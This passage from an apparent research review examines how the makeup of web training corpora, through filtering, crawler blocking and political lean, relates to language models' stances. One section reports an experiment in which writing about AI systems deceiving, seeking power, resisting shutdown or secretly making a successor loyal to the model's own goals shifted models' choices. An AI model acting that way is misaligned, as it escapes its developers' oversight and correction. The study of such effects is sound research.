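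An auditor would do best to start with particular issues rather than the whole corpus. If one page in 20,000 concerns the closure of coal-fired power stations, a random sample of 10,000 pages will probably contain one such page or none, but the 9.7 billion web pages in the Dolma 3 pool would contain about 485,000. The auditor can search for these, check by hand how many relevant pages the search misses, and draw a random sample from the results. The choice of issues affects which publishers appear, since searches on whaling, abortion and nuclear weapons would turn up pages by plenty of campaigners, and searches on accounting standards and spectrum auctions would turn up pages mostly by firms and regulators. The auditor should therefore include both kinds of issue and fix the list before counting anything.

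Each document then needs a publisher label. People can label the largest websites by hand, but the rest are too numerous. In a sample of 200 billion tokens, Wettig and colleagues counted 18,500 sites with more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million sites with fewer. A classifier would have to label the small sites, using each page's text and address. It should record the author as well as the host, because campaigners write opinion columns in newspapers and companies pay for research at think tanks. Deduplication makes the author harder to identify. The Olmo team kept only the most recently crawled copy of near-identical pages, so a charity's press release may survive only under the address of a local paper that reprinted it.

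Stance needs a separate label, with at least three values: for, against and neither. The auditor should count words as well as documents, and multiply each word count by the number of times the training mix uses that text.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier makes errors, and with rare groups those errors can swamp the result. Suppose the question is what share of the documents on coal closures came from advocacy groups. The auditor tests the classifier on documents that people have labelled by hand and measures two rates:

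- Sensitivity is the proportion of real advocacy documents that the classifier marks as advocacy.
- Specificity is the proportion of other documents that it correctly leaves unmarked.

If the true share is t, the classifier will mark

observed share = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for t gives a correction that epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

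t = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Say the classifier marks 1,200 of 10,000 documents, or 12%, and has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. The corrected share is

(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.80 = 8.75%.

The sample therefore contains about 875 advocacy documents. The classifier found 744 of them and wrongly marked 456 others.

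The problem is worse for smaller groups. If governments wrote 0.9% of a corpus, the same classifier would mark 5.7% of it as official, more than six times the true share. An auditor who skipped the correction would conclude that governments were well represented.

The correction is only as accurate as the two rates it uses. With 10,000 documents, the sampling error on the 8.75% is about 0.8 percentage points either way. But if the specificity were really 93%, the corrected share would be 6.4%, and if it were 97%, the share would be 11%. Money is therefore better spent on hand-checking than on a larger sample. Measuring a specificity of about 95% to within one point takes roughly 1,800 hand-labelled documents from outside the group. Those documents have to concern the same issue, because a classifier will mislabel a coal company's policy paper as a campaign report much more often than it will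 mislabel a recipe as one. If the audit counts words, the auditor should also weight the errors by document length.

With several groups, the auditor needs to know how often the classifier mistakes each group for each of the others. Let M be the table of these rates, in which the entry in row i and column j is the probability that a document from group j receives label i. The observed shares o and true shares t are then related by

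o = M t, so t = M⁻¹ o.

This distinguishes, for example, a classifier that mislabels trade associations as charities from one that mislabels universities as charities. The two errors would distort the comparison between advocates and other groups differently.

### What filters keep

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied whose pages are lost when developers filter crawled web text into a training corpus. They collected 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page, and used that page to work out whether an organisation or an individual ran the site, its topic, where it was based and, for individuals, which roles the person claimed. About 7.7 million sites belonged to organisations and 2.6 million to individuals. They then ran one other randomly chosen page from each site through ten filters that developers had used to select good or English text.

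Several of the filters score a page by its resemblance to a reference collection. The researchers' copy of GPT-3's filter compares pages with Wikipedia, books and pages linked by Reddit users. If the filter scored all groups alike, keeping the top-scoring tenth of all pages would keep 10% of each group's pages. Instead, it kept 27% of pages from news and media sites and 22% of those from research and university sites, whose share of all pages would rise from 2.1% to 4.7%. It also kept 38% of pages from self-described correspondents, including foreign correspondents, and 34% of those from historians. When the researchers instead removed the lowest-scoring tenth, home inspectors lost 33% of their pages and estate agents lost 23%.

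Filtering can also favor officials. A filter based on the pages that Wikipedia cites ranked 30% of mayors' pages in its top tenth. The researchers also looked for activists, but that role is not among the ten most kept or most removed for any of the nine filters that score pages with a model. These results support the idea that filtering helps academics and journalists, but they don't settle how it affects activists.

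Lucy and colleagues found that filters scored individuals' pages higher than organisations' pages, though they had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. Individuals' pages made up 25% of the total but 37% of the tenth that the GPT-3 filter scored highest. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, and many were lists of products. Even among sites on the same topic, individuals scored higher with nearly every filter. An advocacy group whose site consists of long articles may therefore score much higher than a shop or a small trade body, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

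Social standing had a smaller effect. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations scored slightly higher on all five model-based quality filters. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) offers a reason: people in relatively powerful positions write a disproportionate share of the news and reference text that developers treat as examples of good writing. A filter trained on those examples will tend to select more text from people like them.

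One language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with East Asia as those associated with Northern Europe. Some of those pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names the detector did not recognise as English. The researchers studied each filter alone, but developers use several in sequence, so the combined effect in a real corpus could be larger or smaller.

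Cruder filters can remove one or more sides of a debate. C4 excludes every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues sampled 100,000 of the excluded pages and found that only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. The rest included medical, legal and political text. The filter removed legislative debates on same-sex marriage as well as text by gay rights campaigners. It also removed 42% of the pages that a dialect model classed as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those it classed as white-aligned English. Long documents were at greater risk because a single banned word was enough to exclude a whole document. The excluded pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average of those that remained.

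Some newer filters favour academic writing. FineWeb-Edu, a subset of the large open web corpus FineWeb, keeps pages that a model rates as educational. Wettig and colleagues found that its selection resembles the mix that best prepares a model for a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. That mix favours science, history and health as topics, and academic writing and question-and-answer forums as formats. Copying only the filter's proportions of topics and formats produced up to 84% of its benefit to the model, so much of the filter's effect comes from changing which kinds of writing the model sees. This was less true of a filter that selects text resembling chatbot conversations, which is closer to the one the Olmo team used.

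### Who blocks the crawlers

Some text never reaches the filters. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to specify which pages crawlers may collect, but compliance is voluntary. Longpre and colleagues note accusations that several AI companies have ignored these files, though later tests found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed them.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected the files of 3,668 news outlets and compared them with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets on political leaning and accuracy. In the late summer of 2025, 34.2% of the outlets blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. The rate varied enormously:

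| Outlets rated as | Blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

Suppose that neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets each supplied a third of a corpus's news text, that large and small outlets block equally often, and that the developer's crawler obeys the blocks. Blocking alone would then shift the news text towards partisan outlets, cutting the neutral share to 19% and raising the left-leaning share to 37% and the right-leaning share to 44%.

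The gap between left and right is less certain than the gap between neutral and partisan. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti repeated the comparison for 15,200 websites of all kinds, measuring each site's audience by whether Democrats or Republicans had shared the site more often on Twitter. Of the sites with a balanced audience, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those with a strongly Democratic audience and 7.0% of those with a strongly Republican one. In September 2022, before the chatbot boom, balanced and one-sided sites had blocked Common Crawl's crawler at similar rates, about 3% in both groups.

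### Did the corpus change?

If moderate sites are withdrawing, their share of new corpora should fall. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared FineWeb's releases from 2020 and 2025, each with more than 170 billion tokens, and report these shares of tokens:

| Source of text | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlets with high factual reporting | 0.46% | 0.26% |
| Hyperpartisan right | 19.3% | 24.8% |
| Hyperpartisan left | 18.9% | 22.4% |
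| All sites with strongly one-sided audiences | 27.7% | 31.0% |

The paper doesn't state what these are percentages of, and they can't all be shares of the same total. The two hyperpartisan rows add up to 47% in 2025, which is far too much to be a share of all of FineWeb, since Longpre and colleagues put news of every kind at 12% to 23% of similar corpora. Those rows are more likely shares of the text from sites that have a political rating. The first row looks like a share of all of FineWeb. More than half of the outlets must have had a high factual rating for the overall blocking rate to be 34.2%, and they could hardly have supplied only 0.26% of the rated text.

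The figures are also inconsistent. The paper's discussion section gives increases of 54.6% for the hyperpartisan left and 43.5% for the hyperpartisan right since 2023, while the rows above work out to 19% and 29% since 2020. Partisan sites probably gained ground, since all the figures show an increase, but the size of the gain is unclear. The figures also don't prove that blocking was the cause, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that it was. Common Crawl's sample of the web and the web itself both changed over those five years.

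When "hyperpartisan" describes a site's audience, it is also a misleading label for some of this text. The researchers looked for word pairs that were unusually common on such sites. On the left these included "student" with "Yale", "grants" with "NIH" (the US agency that funds medical research) and "union" with "workers". On the right they included "Jesus" with "God", "pro" with "life", and "family" with "AFA" (probably the American Family Association, a conservative campaign group). Much of the text therefore seems to come from universities, unions, churches and advocacy groups. Their growing share fits the hypothesis about academics and advocates better than the label suggests, though word pairs can't show how much each group contributed.

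### Why blocking favours those who want to be read

When a chatbot answers from a newspaper's reporting, the newspaper may lose a visit and the income from it. A campaign group, state broadcaster or shop still gets its message to the reader when a chatbot draws on its text.

Blocking rates and paywalls both fit this explanation. GPTBot is blocked by 4.0% of shopping sites, 9.0% of education sites and over 14% of news and entertainment sites. Longpre and colleagues found paywalls on 24.6% of the 2,000 largest sources, where news is common, and on 1.6% of randomly chosen sites. Among the largest sources, the share of news text on sites that fully blocked an AI-related crawler rose from 3% to nearly 45% in the year to April 2024. Longpre and colleagues expected corpora that follow these restrictions to shift towards shops and the sites of organisations, the category that includes advocacy groups.

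Size may also explain some of the difference in blocking by political leaning. A quarter of the thousand most visited websites block GPTBot, compared with about a tenth of the top million, and large, moderate newspapers are more likely to have lawyers and technical staff to deal with crawlers. The comparison by political leaning doesn't hold popularity constant, so it can't separate the effect of wanting payment from the effect of having the staff to block crawlers.

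The Olmo team's crawler did not bypass paywalls, so academic fields in which researchers routinely post free copies of their papers will be better represented than fields in which they don't.

Blocking does not remove text that crawlers have already collected. More than 20% of FineWeb-Edu's pre-2024 tokens came from sites that have since blocked Common Crawl. A new model can still learn from a newspaper's coverage of the 2016 US election while missing its coverage of last year, so the shift towards partisan sources should be strongest on recent events.

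Some publishers, including the *Wall Street Journal*, *The Times* of London and *Le Monde*, let OpenAI's crawlers in under licensing agreements but block others. OpenAI may therefore train on professional journalism that is disappearing from open corpora, while a developer that relies on Common Crawl alone will have a larger share of text from people who publish to persuade.

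## Correlational studies: whether models' stances follow their corpora

Researchers measure the stances in a corpus, ask a model trained on it about the same issues, and calculate how closely the model's answers match those stances. Ceron and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using the Olmo 3 models and two older families, Falcon and Pythia.

### The political lean of the documents

The corpora are too large to classify in full, so the team drew random samples using reservoir sampling. They went through each corpus once, keeping the first N documents. They then kept each later document, the kth, with probability N/k, and each one they kept replaced a random document already in the sample. This gave every document the same chance of selection. For Olmo 2, an earlier model, the samples came to about 300,000 pretraining and 200,000 midtraining documents.

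Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled each document as left, right or neutral. They were told to consider its vocabulary ("death tax" or "estate tax"), its agreement with either side of American politics, and what it left out. If only one model found a lean, the document counted as leaning that way.

On average, about 5.4% of pretraining documents and 2.5% of post-training documents leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one in the pretraining corpora, by 4.5 to one in the preference data, and by 6.3 to one in the fine-tuning examples. In the Olmo 2 data, which a different classifier labelled, the ratios were higher, at about 3 to one in pretraining and midtraining and 12 to one in the fine-tuning examples. The direction of the imbalance is therefore more certain than its size. Ceron and colleagues don't recommend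 including equal amounts of left- and right-leaning text.

The classifiers probably undercount left-leaning documents. On news articles that people had labelled by hand, Qwen alone identified 73% of the right-leaning articles but only 51% of the left-leaning ones, and classified most of the rest as neutral. If it identified documents in the corpora at the same rates, a measured left-to-right ratio of 2 would correspond to a true ratio of about 2 × 0.73 / 0.51 = 2.9.

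That calculation doesn't account for false positives. Qwen marked 10% of the neutral news articles as having a lean. The rate must be lower for ordinary web pages, but even at 2%, false positives would make up more than a third of all marked documents, and nobody knows which way they would shift the ratio.

As a check, the team counted documents from 94 news outlets with a known lean. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of these documents in the three corpora that record web addresses. This is weaker support than it looks, because 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were left-leaning, so a corpus that took the same number of documents from each outlet would have given nearly the same result. The check also covered only documents that the classifiers had marked as left or right, so it isn't fully independent of them.

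### Eight policy issues

A general lean is too coarse to compare with a model's answers, so the team also classified the documents' stances on eight policy issues. The table gives the counts for RefinedWeb, the corpus they paired with Falcon. The net stance is (support − oppose) / (support + oppose).

| Policy | Documents in support | Documents opposed | Net stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 839 | 217 | +0.59 |
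| Liberal society (such as minority rights) | 2,044 | 641 | +0.52 |
| Expanded welfare state | 658 | 310 | +0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | +0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy (such as budget cuts) | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

The researchers count support for the first four policies as left-wing and support for the last four as right-wing, so RefinedWeb leans left on all eight. The lean is slight on migration and policing and strong on economics. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 topics in C4 and found that the corpus leaned strongly left on social questions such as abortion and gender equality but was fairly balanced on economic ones. Both corpora come from Common Crawl, so the disagreement probably comes more from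 how the two studies defined and labelled their topics than from the text.

To measure the models' stances, Ceron and colleagues took their 239 test statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, which match voters with parties. They averaged each model's answers by policy, which gave eight pairs of numbers: the documents' stance xᵢ and the model's stance yᵢ on each issue. The Pearson correlation between them is

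r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the eight issues. It equals 1 if the eight points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

| Model | Training text | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Pretraining corpus | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Midtraining corpus | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
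| Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning examples | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average correlation is 0.88, including the final version of Olmo 3, which also had a correlation of 0.93 with the preference data. The researchers call the intervals tight, but Falcon's ranges from a moderate correlation to a nearly perfect one. With only eight points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant. Pythia's is 0.66, which the researchers attribute to its many invalid answers. This result isn't evidence against a link, because the difference between it and the average could easily be due to chance.

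### A shared lean is enough for a high correlation

The choice of issues makes a high correlation easy to get. Any corpus that leans left throughout will have positive scores on four issues and negative scores on the other four, and any left-leaning model will show the same pattern, wherever its lean came from.

Suppose a developer trained a model to take the left-wing side of every issue equally strongly. Its scores would contain no information about on which issues RefinedWeb leans most, but they would still correlate with the net stances in the table above at 0.91, slightly higher than Falcon's.

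The correlations therefore show mainly that the corpora and the models lean the same way. A stricter test would score every issue in the left-wing direction and check whether a model leans furthest where its corpus does. The only sign of such a match comes from one issue, law and order, which had the weakest stance in most of the corpora and in most of the models' answers.

The correlations also don't show that a model matches its own corpus better than another model's, because the stances in the four pretraining and midtraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. Falcon's answers would probably match Olmo's corpus about as well as they match its own corpus, RefinedWeb.

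### Supreme Court cases

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used more issues and added a comparison with public opinion. They took 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, guns and voting rules, for which a survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans whether they agreed with the court. They asked eight post-trained models the same questions, using six versions of each question and sampling five answers per version.

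To measure the corpora's stances, the researchers searched five corpora for keywords from each case. In Dolma, the corpus behind the first Olmo models, the search yielded between 57 and 2,005 usable documents per case. They then used Llama-3-70B to rate each document's support for the ruling from 1 to 5.

The stances of two Olmo models correlated with those in Dolma at 0.63 and 0.57. With 32 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the higher figure is roughly 0.36 to 0.80. Most of the models, including both Olmo models, did not correlate significantly with the survey's Democrats, its Republicans or the public as a whole.

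The researchers also tested whether the differences between correlations could be due to chance. They used the Williams test, which accounts for the dependence between two correlations that share the same model's answers. GPT-4o and both Olmo models matched Dolma and two other corpora significantly better than they matched the surveyed groups.

This comparison partly answers the objection that the models matched the corpora only because both lean left. If that were so, the models should have matched Democratic voters about as well. A shared lean could still explain the result for Llama-3-70B, which correlated at 0.53 with the nearest public equivalent of its corpus and at 0.48 with Democrats. The test couldn't distinguish between the two correlations.

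The evidence linking models' stances to a particular corpus is weak here too. Only the Olmo models are known to have trained on Dolma, the corpus used in the comparison. GPT-4o's answers also matched Dolma, though its training data is secret. Its answers may resemble web text in general, or the models may resemble one another for some other reason.

Keyword searches also return documents that don't argue about the ruling. *Jones v. Mississippi* made it easier to sentence juveniles to life without parole. Only 29% of survey respondents agreed with the court, but the Dolma documents averaged 4.0 out of 5 in support. Some may have been crime reports that described a sentence without defending it.

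Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the Olmo models' stances and their post-training data, but they found relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in one dataset and 10 in the other.

### Other explanations for the match

The researchers use language models to take their measurements. In the Supreme Court study, Llama-3-70B rated the documents and was also one of the eight models tested. If its ratings of ambiguous documents lean toward its own answers, the corpus will appear to match its stances, and those of any model that answers similarly. On 60 documents, its ratings correlated at 0.68 with those of a human annotator, which is low enough to allow for such a bias. Hand-labelling a few hundred documents on each issue would show how large any bias is.

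Models can also influence the data that later models are trained on. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) suggests that ChatGPT's left-leaning answers may have spread to other chatbots whose developers used those answers as training examples. In that case, a correlation between a model's stances and its fine-tuning examples would partly reflect an earlier model's stances. This matters less for older pretraining corpora, which contain little chatbot text.

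A political lean might also come from training that has nothing to do with politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues studied reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. They trained three sizes of Pythia to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets of everyday and scientific facts with political content removed. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on matching topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the left-wing statements scored higher on average. This preference was strong on labour unions, but right-wing statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

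Pretraining could still be the origin. Pythia had already been trained on the Pile, where left-wing statements may appear more often in the kinds of writing that also state facts accurately. Training for truthfulness could then have raised the scores of both truthful and left-wing statements. Fulay and colleagues found that, for most of the datasets, simple differences in wording did not explain the lean, so its source is unresolved.

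### Do base models already lean?

If chatbots get their political lean from pretraining text, base models should already show it. Rozado tested this by giving 11 political orientation quizzes to 24 chatbots and five base models. The chatbots scored left of centre on nearly every quiz, while the base models scored near the centre, and most base models were hard to distinguish from a program that picked answers at random.

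Some of the base models may have been answering almost at random. On average, 42% of their replies were invalid. When a person checked a sample of the automated scoring, they agreed with it on 56% of the base models' answers, compared with 93% of the chatbots'. Random answers pull a score towards the centre. If a model answers at random 60% of the time and otherwise takes the left-wing side 80% of the time, it will give left-wing answers in 62% of cases (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8). Rozado calls the result inconclusive and notes that a lean from pretraining might appear only after fine-tuning, even if politically neutral, has taught a model to answer coherently.

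In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) added questions from the World Values Survey to quiz items and let the models answer in their own words. They also found that base models scored near zero on average and post-trained versions scored further left. But an average near zero can hide large swings in both directions, and the base models' results depended heavily on the instruction. The base version of Llama 2 leaned moderately left after "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right after "Please respond to the provided statement."

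Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, had models write policy proposals and comments on 290 public figures. The base models used phrases typical of Democratic members of Congress slightly more than Republican ones, mostly proposed left-wing policies, and wrote a little more favourably about left-of-centre figures. All three tendencies were weaker than in chatbots. But the same base models again scored near the centre on three political quizzes, which suggests that the quizzes miss a mild lean.

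The strongest evidence for post-training comes from Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They asked the base and post-trained versions of three models questions from two large surveys of American voters. They ran each version ten times, reversing the order of the answers in half the runs. They excluded a fourth base model because it always chose whichever answer came first. The other three gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time, so erratic answering is a less convincing explanation here.

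On the 2022 survey, where negative scores are further left, strong Democrats averaged −3.1. The base versions of Qwen and Falcon scored near the centre, and base Llama 3.1 scored −1.7. After post-training, all three scored about −2.75, a leftward shift of 3.4 points for Qwen, 2.9 for Falcon and 1.0 for Llama.

Even a consistent score near the centre doesn't prove that a corpus is balanced. The study's standard prompt tells the model to pretend to be an American voter, and the typical American voter gives a mixture of liberal and conservative answers. The three base models also gave a mixture, which may show that they can imitate a voter, whatever the balance of opinion in their corpora.

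Ceron and colleagues argue that the match between data and model already exists after pretraining. The Olmo 3 base model leaned in the same direction as its later versions, though not significantly on two of the eight issues, and post-training raised the correlation only from 0.91 to 0.96. But a correlation measures the pattern of stances, not their size. It would not change if post-training made every stance five times as strong, so the small rise is compatible with the large shifts that Aldahoul and colleagues measured.

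Most plausibly, pretraining leaves a weak lean that base models express unreliably, and post-training makes it stronger and more consistent. Bhatia and colleagues' results on supervised fine-tuning also fit this interpretation. It is unclear how much of the strengthening comes from learning to answer questions and how much from the post-training data, which leans further left than the pretraining corpora.

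### Left and right are not interest groups

None of these studies recorded what kind of group published each document. A document that favours stricter emission limits counts as left-leaning whether a climate charity, a university, an environment ministry, a solar company or a retired teacher wrote it, so two corpora could have the same ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents but entirely different publishers.

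The web addresses in the Olmo 2 data partly show who wrote the left- and right-leaning text. The blogging services BlogSpot and WordPress supplied the most documents with a political lean. Among the 25 largest sources in the midtraining corpus, blogs supplied 21% of right-leaning documents and 7% of left-leaning ones, while leading news outlets supplied 1% and 14%. This suggests that journalists contribute more to the left-leaning text and bloggers more to the right-leaning text. Advocates could also contribute a lot, since thousands of small campaign sites would be missing from the top 25 and some campaigners publish on WordPress.

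Academ writing is even harder to identify with a left-right label. A paper that estimates the harvest lost to each degree of warming may favour no policy, and a classifier should label it neutral. Ceron and colleagues sorted 30,000 neutral documents by topic. The top topics were casual conversation, programming and arithmetic, followed by groups that included cancer research. A measure of left and right would miss any effect such text has on a model.

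Left-right labels can also be misleading when applied to models. Aldahoul and colleagues found that GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative of their models when they compared its votes on bills with those of members of Congress, but among the most liberal when they compared its survey answers with those of voters. The wording of questions matters too. Faulborn and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 agreed that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, and that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. The first answer counts as right-wing and the second as left-wing, though many people would accept both.

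The left-leaning text in these corpora could reflect an excess of advocates and academics, but an excess of journalists would produce the same figures. To separate the groups, researchers would need to label publishers and choose issues on which the groups disagree. For example, many economists oppose rent control, which many tenants' organisations support. Many biologists regard genetically modified crops as safe to eat, while several environmental groups campaign against them. If a model's answers matched the academics' views on such questions, its stance probably didn't come from campaigners' text.

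## Controlled experiments: what happens when one group's text is added

To test how training text affects a model, researchers train copies of it on text that differs in one respect and ask each copy the same questions. They can then check whether adding text changes the answers, whether the change is proportional to the amount added, and whether post-training undoes it.

Few controlled experiments vary the amount of training text from a particular interest group, though some have used Chinese state news. Others vary the amount of text about AI misbehaving, how often the training answers match those of one section of the public, or the wording of passages about animals.

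### Does more text move the model?

AI safety researchers publish many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people, seek power or resist shutdown, because they want developers to prevent this behaviour, which they call misaligned. Novelists, screenwriters and journalists also write about such systems. A model trained on this text learns how writers expect an AI to act, and it may act the same way when a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant.

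*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this idea by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. Each version received 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion of midtraining text. One used ordinary web text, and another used the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two used ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems misbehaved in one version and behaved well in the other.

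The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions each. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles, podcasts and textbooks on AI safety. The machine-written documents covered situations like those in the article and podcast scenarios, but the researchers generated none for the textbook scenarios. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

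| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The filtering result is the most informative about publishing skew, because the filter removed real web text. Misaligned choices fell by 14 percentage points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. This is good evidence that what people publish about a subject can change a model's behaviour. But the filter removed neutral and favourable text about AI as well as warnings and science fiction, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from losing safety researchers' writing. Tice and colleagues also suspect that the filtered model simply knew little about the dilemmas in the test.

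If safety researchers' writing did contribute, it pushed the model toward what they were warning against. So we can't tell from a group's publishing skew R which way its text will move a model. A campaign against police corruption, for example, might teach a model both that corruption is wrong and that police officers are typically corrupt.

The evidence from the added negative documents is weaker. They raised misaligned choices by 6 percentage points on the questions they matched and had no effect on the others. A model picking at random would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, so even the model trained on these documents showed no clear preference for misaligned actions.

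The positive documents had a much larger effect, which extended to questions for which the researchers had written no documents. But the documents closely matched the test material, with about 2,800 for each matched question and 7.5 million in all, far more than any campaign publishes. The textbook questions also concern the same kinds of behaviour, so they don't show that the effect extends to very different situations. Each version took about 20,000 processor-hours to train, so the researchers trained each only once, and some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

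A few thousand documents can also have an effect if the model trains on them after pretraining. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) further trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on machine-written documents that presented concern for animals as part of good institutional practice. The model scored 55.7% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 44.8% for a copy trained on documents about urban density. This comparison helps rule out the possibility that extra training on any documents would have raised the score. Another AI model graded the answers, and the researchers had not yet compared its grades with those of human experts. Both researchers work for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, which tries to make AI systems more compassionate towards animals.

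### Is the effect proportional?

In the experiment on AI text, filtering out 46.5 billion tokens of pretraining text reduced misaligned choices on the matched questions by 14 points, while adding 5 billion tokens of positive documents reduced them by 36 points. Per token, the added text had more than twenty times the effect, presumably because each document described the kind of decision being tested, while much of the removed text only mentioned AI.

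Tice and colleagues also tried adding positive documents only in a final stage of one billion tokens, which took about 500 million tokens of documents instead of 5.5 billion. After post-training, the model with late documents chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model with documents throughout. A group's share of the midtraining text may therefore matter more than its share of the much larger pretraining corpus. For Olmo 3, that would favour academics, Wikipedia editors and Reddit users.

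In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly varied the proportions in post-training data. Their results show how models respond to an imbalance in example answers and may not apply to an imbalance in web pages.

They started from the American poll questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair, they kept only questions on which the groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They set half of these questions aside and produced 25 rewordings of each of the others. They then built 11 training sets, raising one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, with the other group supplying the rest. They trained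 three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on these sets.

The agreement score measures which group a trained model sides with:

Agr = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ is the number of questions on which the model gives group 1's most common answer and n₂ is the number on which it gives group 2's. The amplification score compares this with p, group 1's share of the training answers:

Amp = Agr − p if p is above 0.5, and p − Agr if p is below 0.5.

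Suppose that 70% of the training answers are Democratic. On 100 test questions, the model gives the Democratic answer 86 times, the Republican answer 12 times and some other answer twice. Leaving out the two other answers, its agreement score is 86/98 = 0.88, so its amplification score is 0.88 − 0.70 = 0.18, or 18 points. A positive score like this means that the model exaggerated the imbalance in its data. A score of zero would mean that it reproduced the imbalance exactly, and a negative score would mean that its answers leaned Democratic less than the data did.

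The next table shows the average amplification for Llama 3.1 on the party questions. Rewordings of the "covered" questions appeared in training, while the "uncovered" questions were set aside. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several answers to a question and receives a reward for those that match a target. Where training had several stages, only the last used the unequal mixture. The averages exclude the 0%, 50% and 100% mixtures, and the highest possible average for the rest is 25 points.

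| Training stages | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | +13.8 | −4.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | +17.9 | −2.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | +11.4 | −5.5 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, then GRPO | +0.2 | −10.5 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, then DPO | +17.3 | −4.1 |

Amplification was positive on covered questions in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, group and training sequence, and negative on uncovered questions in 43. The models still moved towards the majority on uncovered questions, especially as its opponents' share fell from half to about 30%. Their answers changed little as that share fell further. A group that supplies most of the answers on one set of issues can therefore also influence a model's answers on other issues, though less strongly.

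Part of the amplification comes from recording only a model's most probable answer. If 70% of the examples for every question carry the Democratic answer, a perfect predictor gives that answer a probability of about 0.7. Since that is the higher probability, its recorded answer is Democratic on every question and its agreement score is 1. When Liu and colleagues used the models' full probabilities instead, amplification was smaller for all five training sequences but did not disappear. Having a chatbot always give its most probable answer would have the same effect as recording only that answer, so a modest majority in its training data could become near-unanimity in what users read.

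Having models write out their reasoning before answering largely removed the amplification. Their answers still favored the larger group, but roughly in proportion to its share of the training data, so 70% Democratic data produced an agreement score of about 0.7. For supervised fine-tuning and DPO, however, GPT-5.4 had written the example reasoning to support whichever answer the researchers had assigned, so the models' reasoning was not an independent assessment of the issue.

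The amount of amplification could be different for web text, because web pages often contain clues about who wrote them, while the poll examples don't indicate who gave each answer. A model can use such clues to keep different authors' views separate, as in Andreas's toy encyclopedia. No published experiment seems to have varied two groups' shares of a pretraining corpus in this way.

### Does every word count equally?

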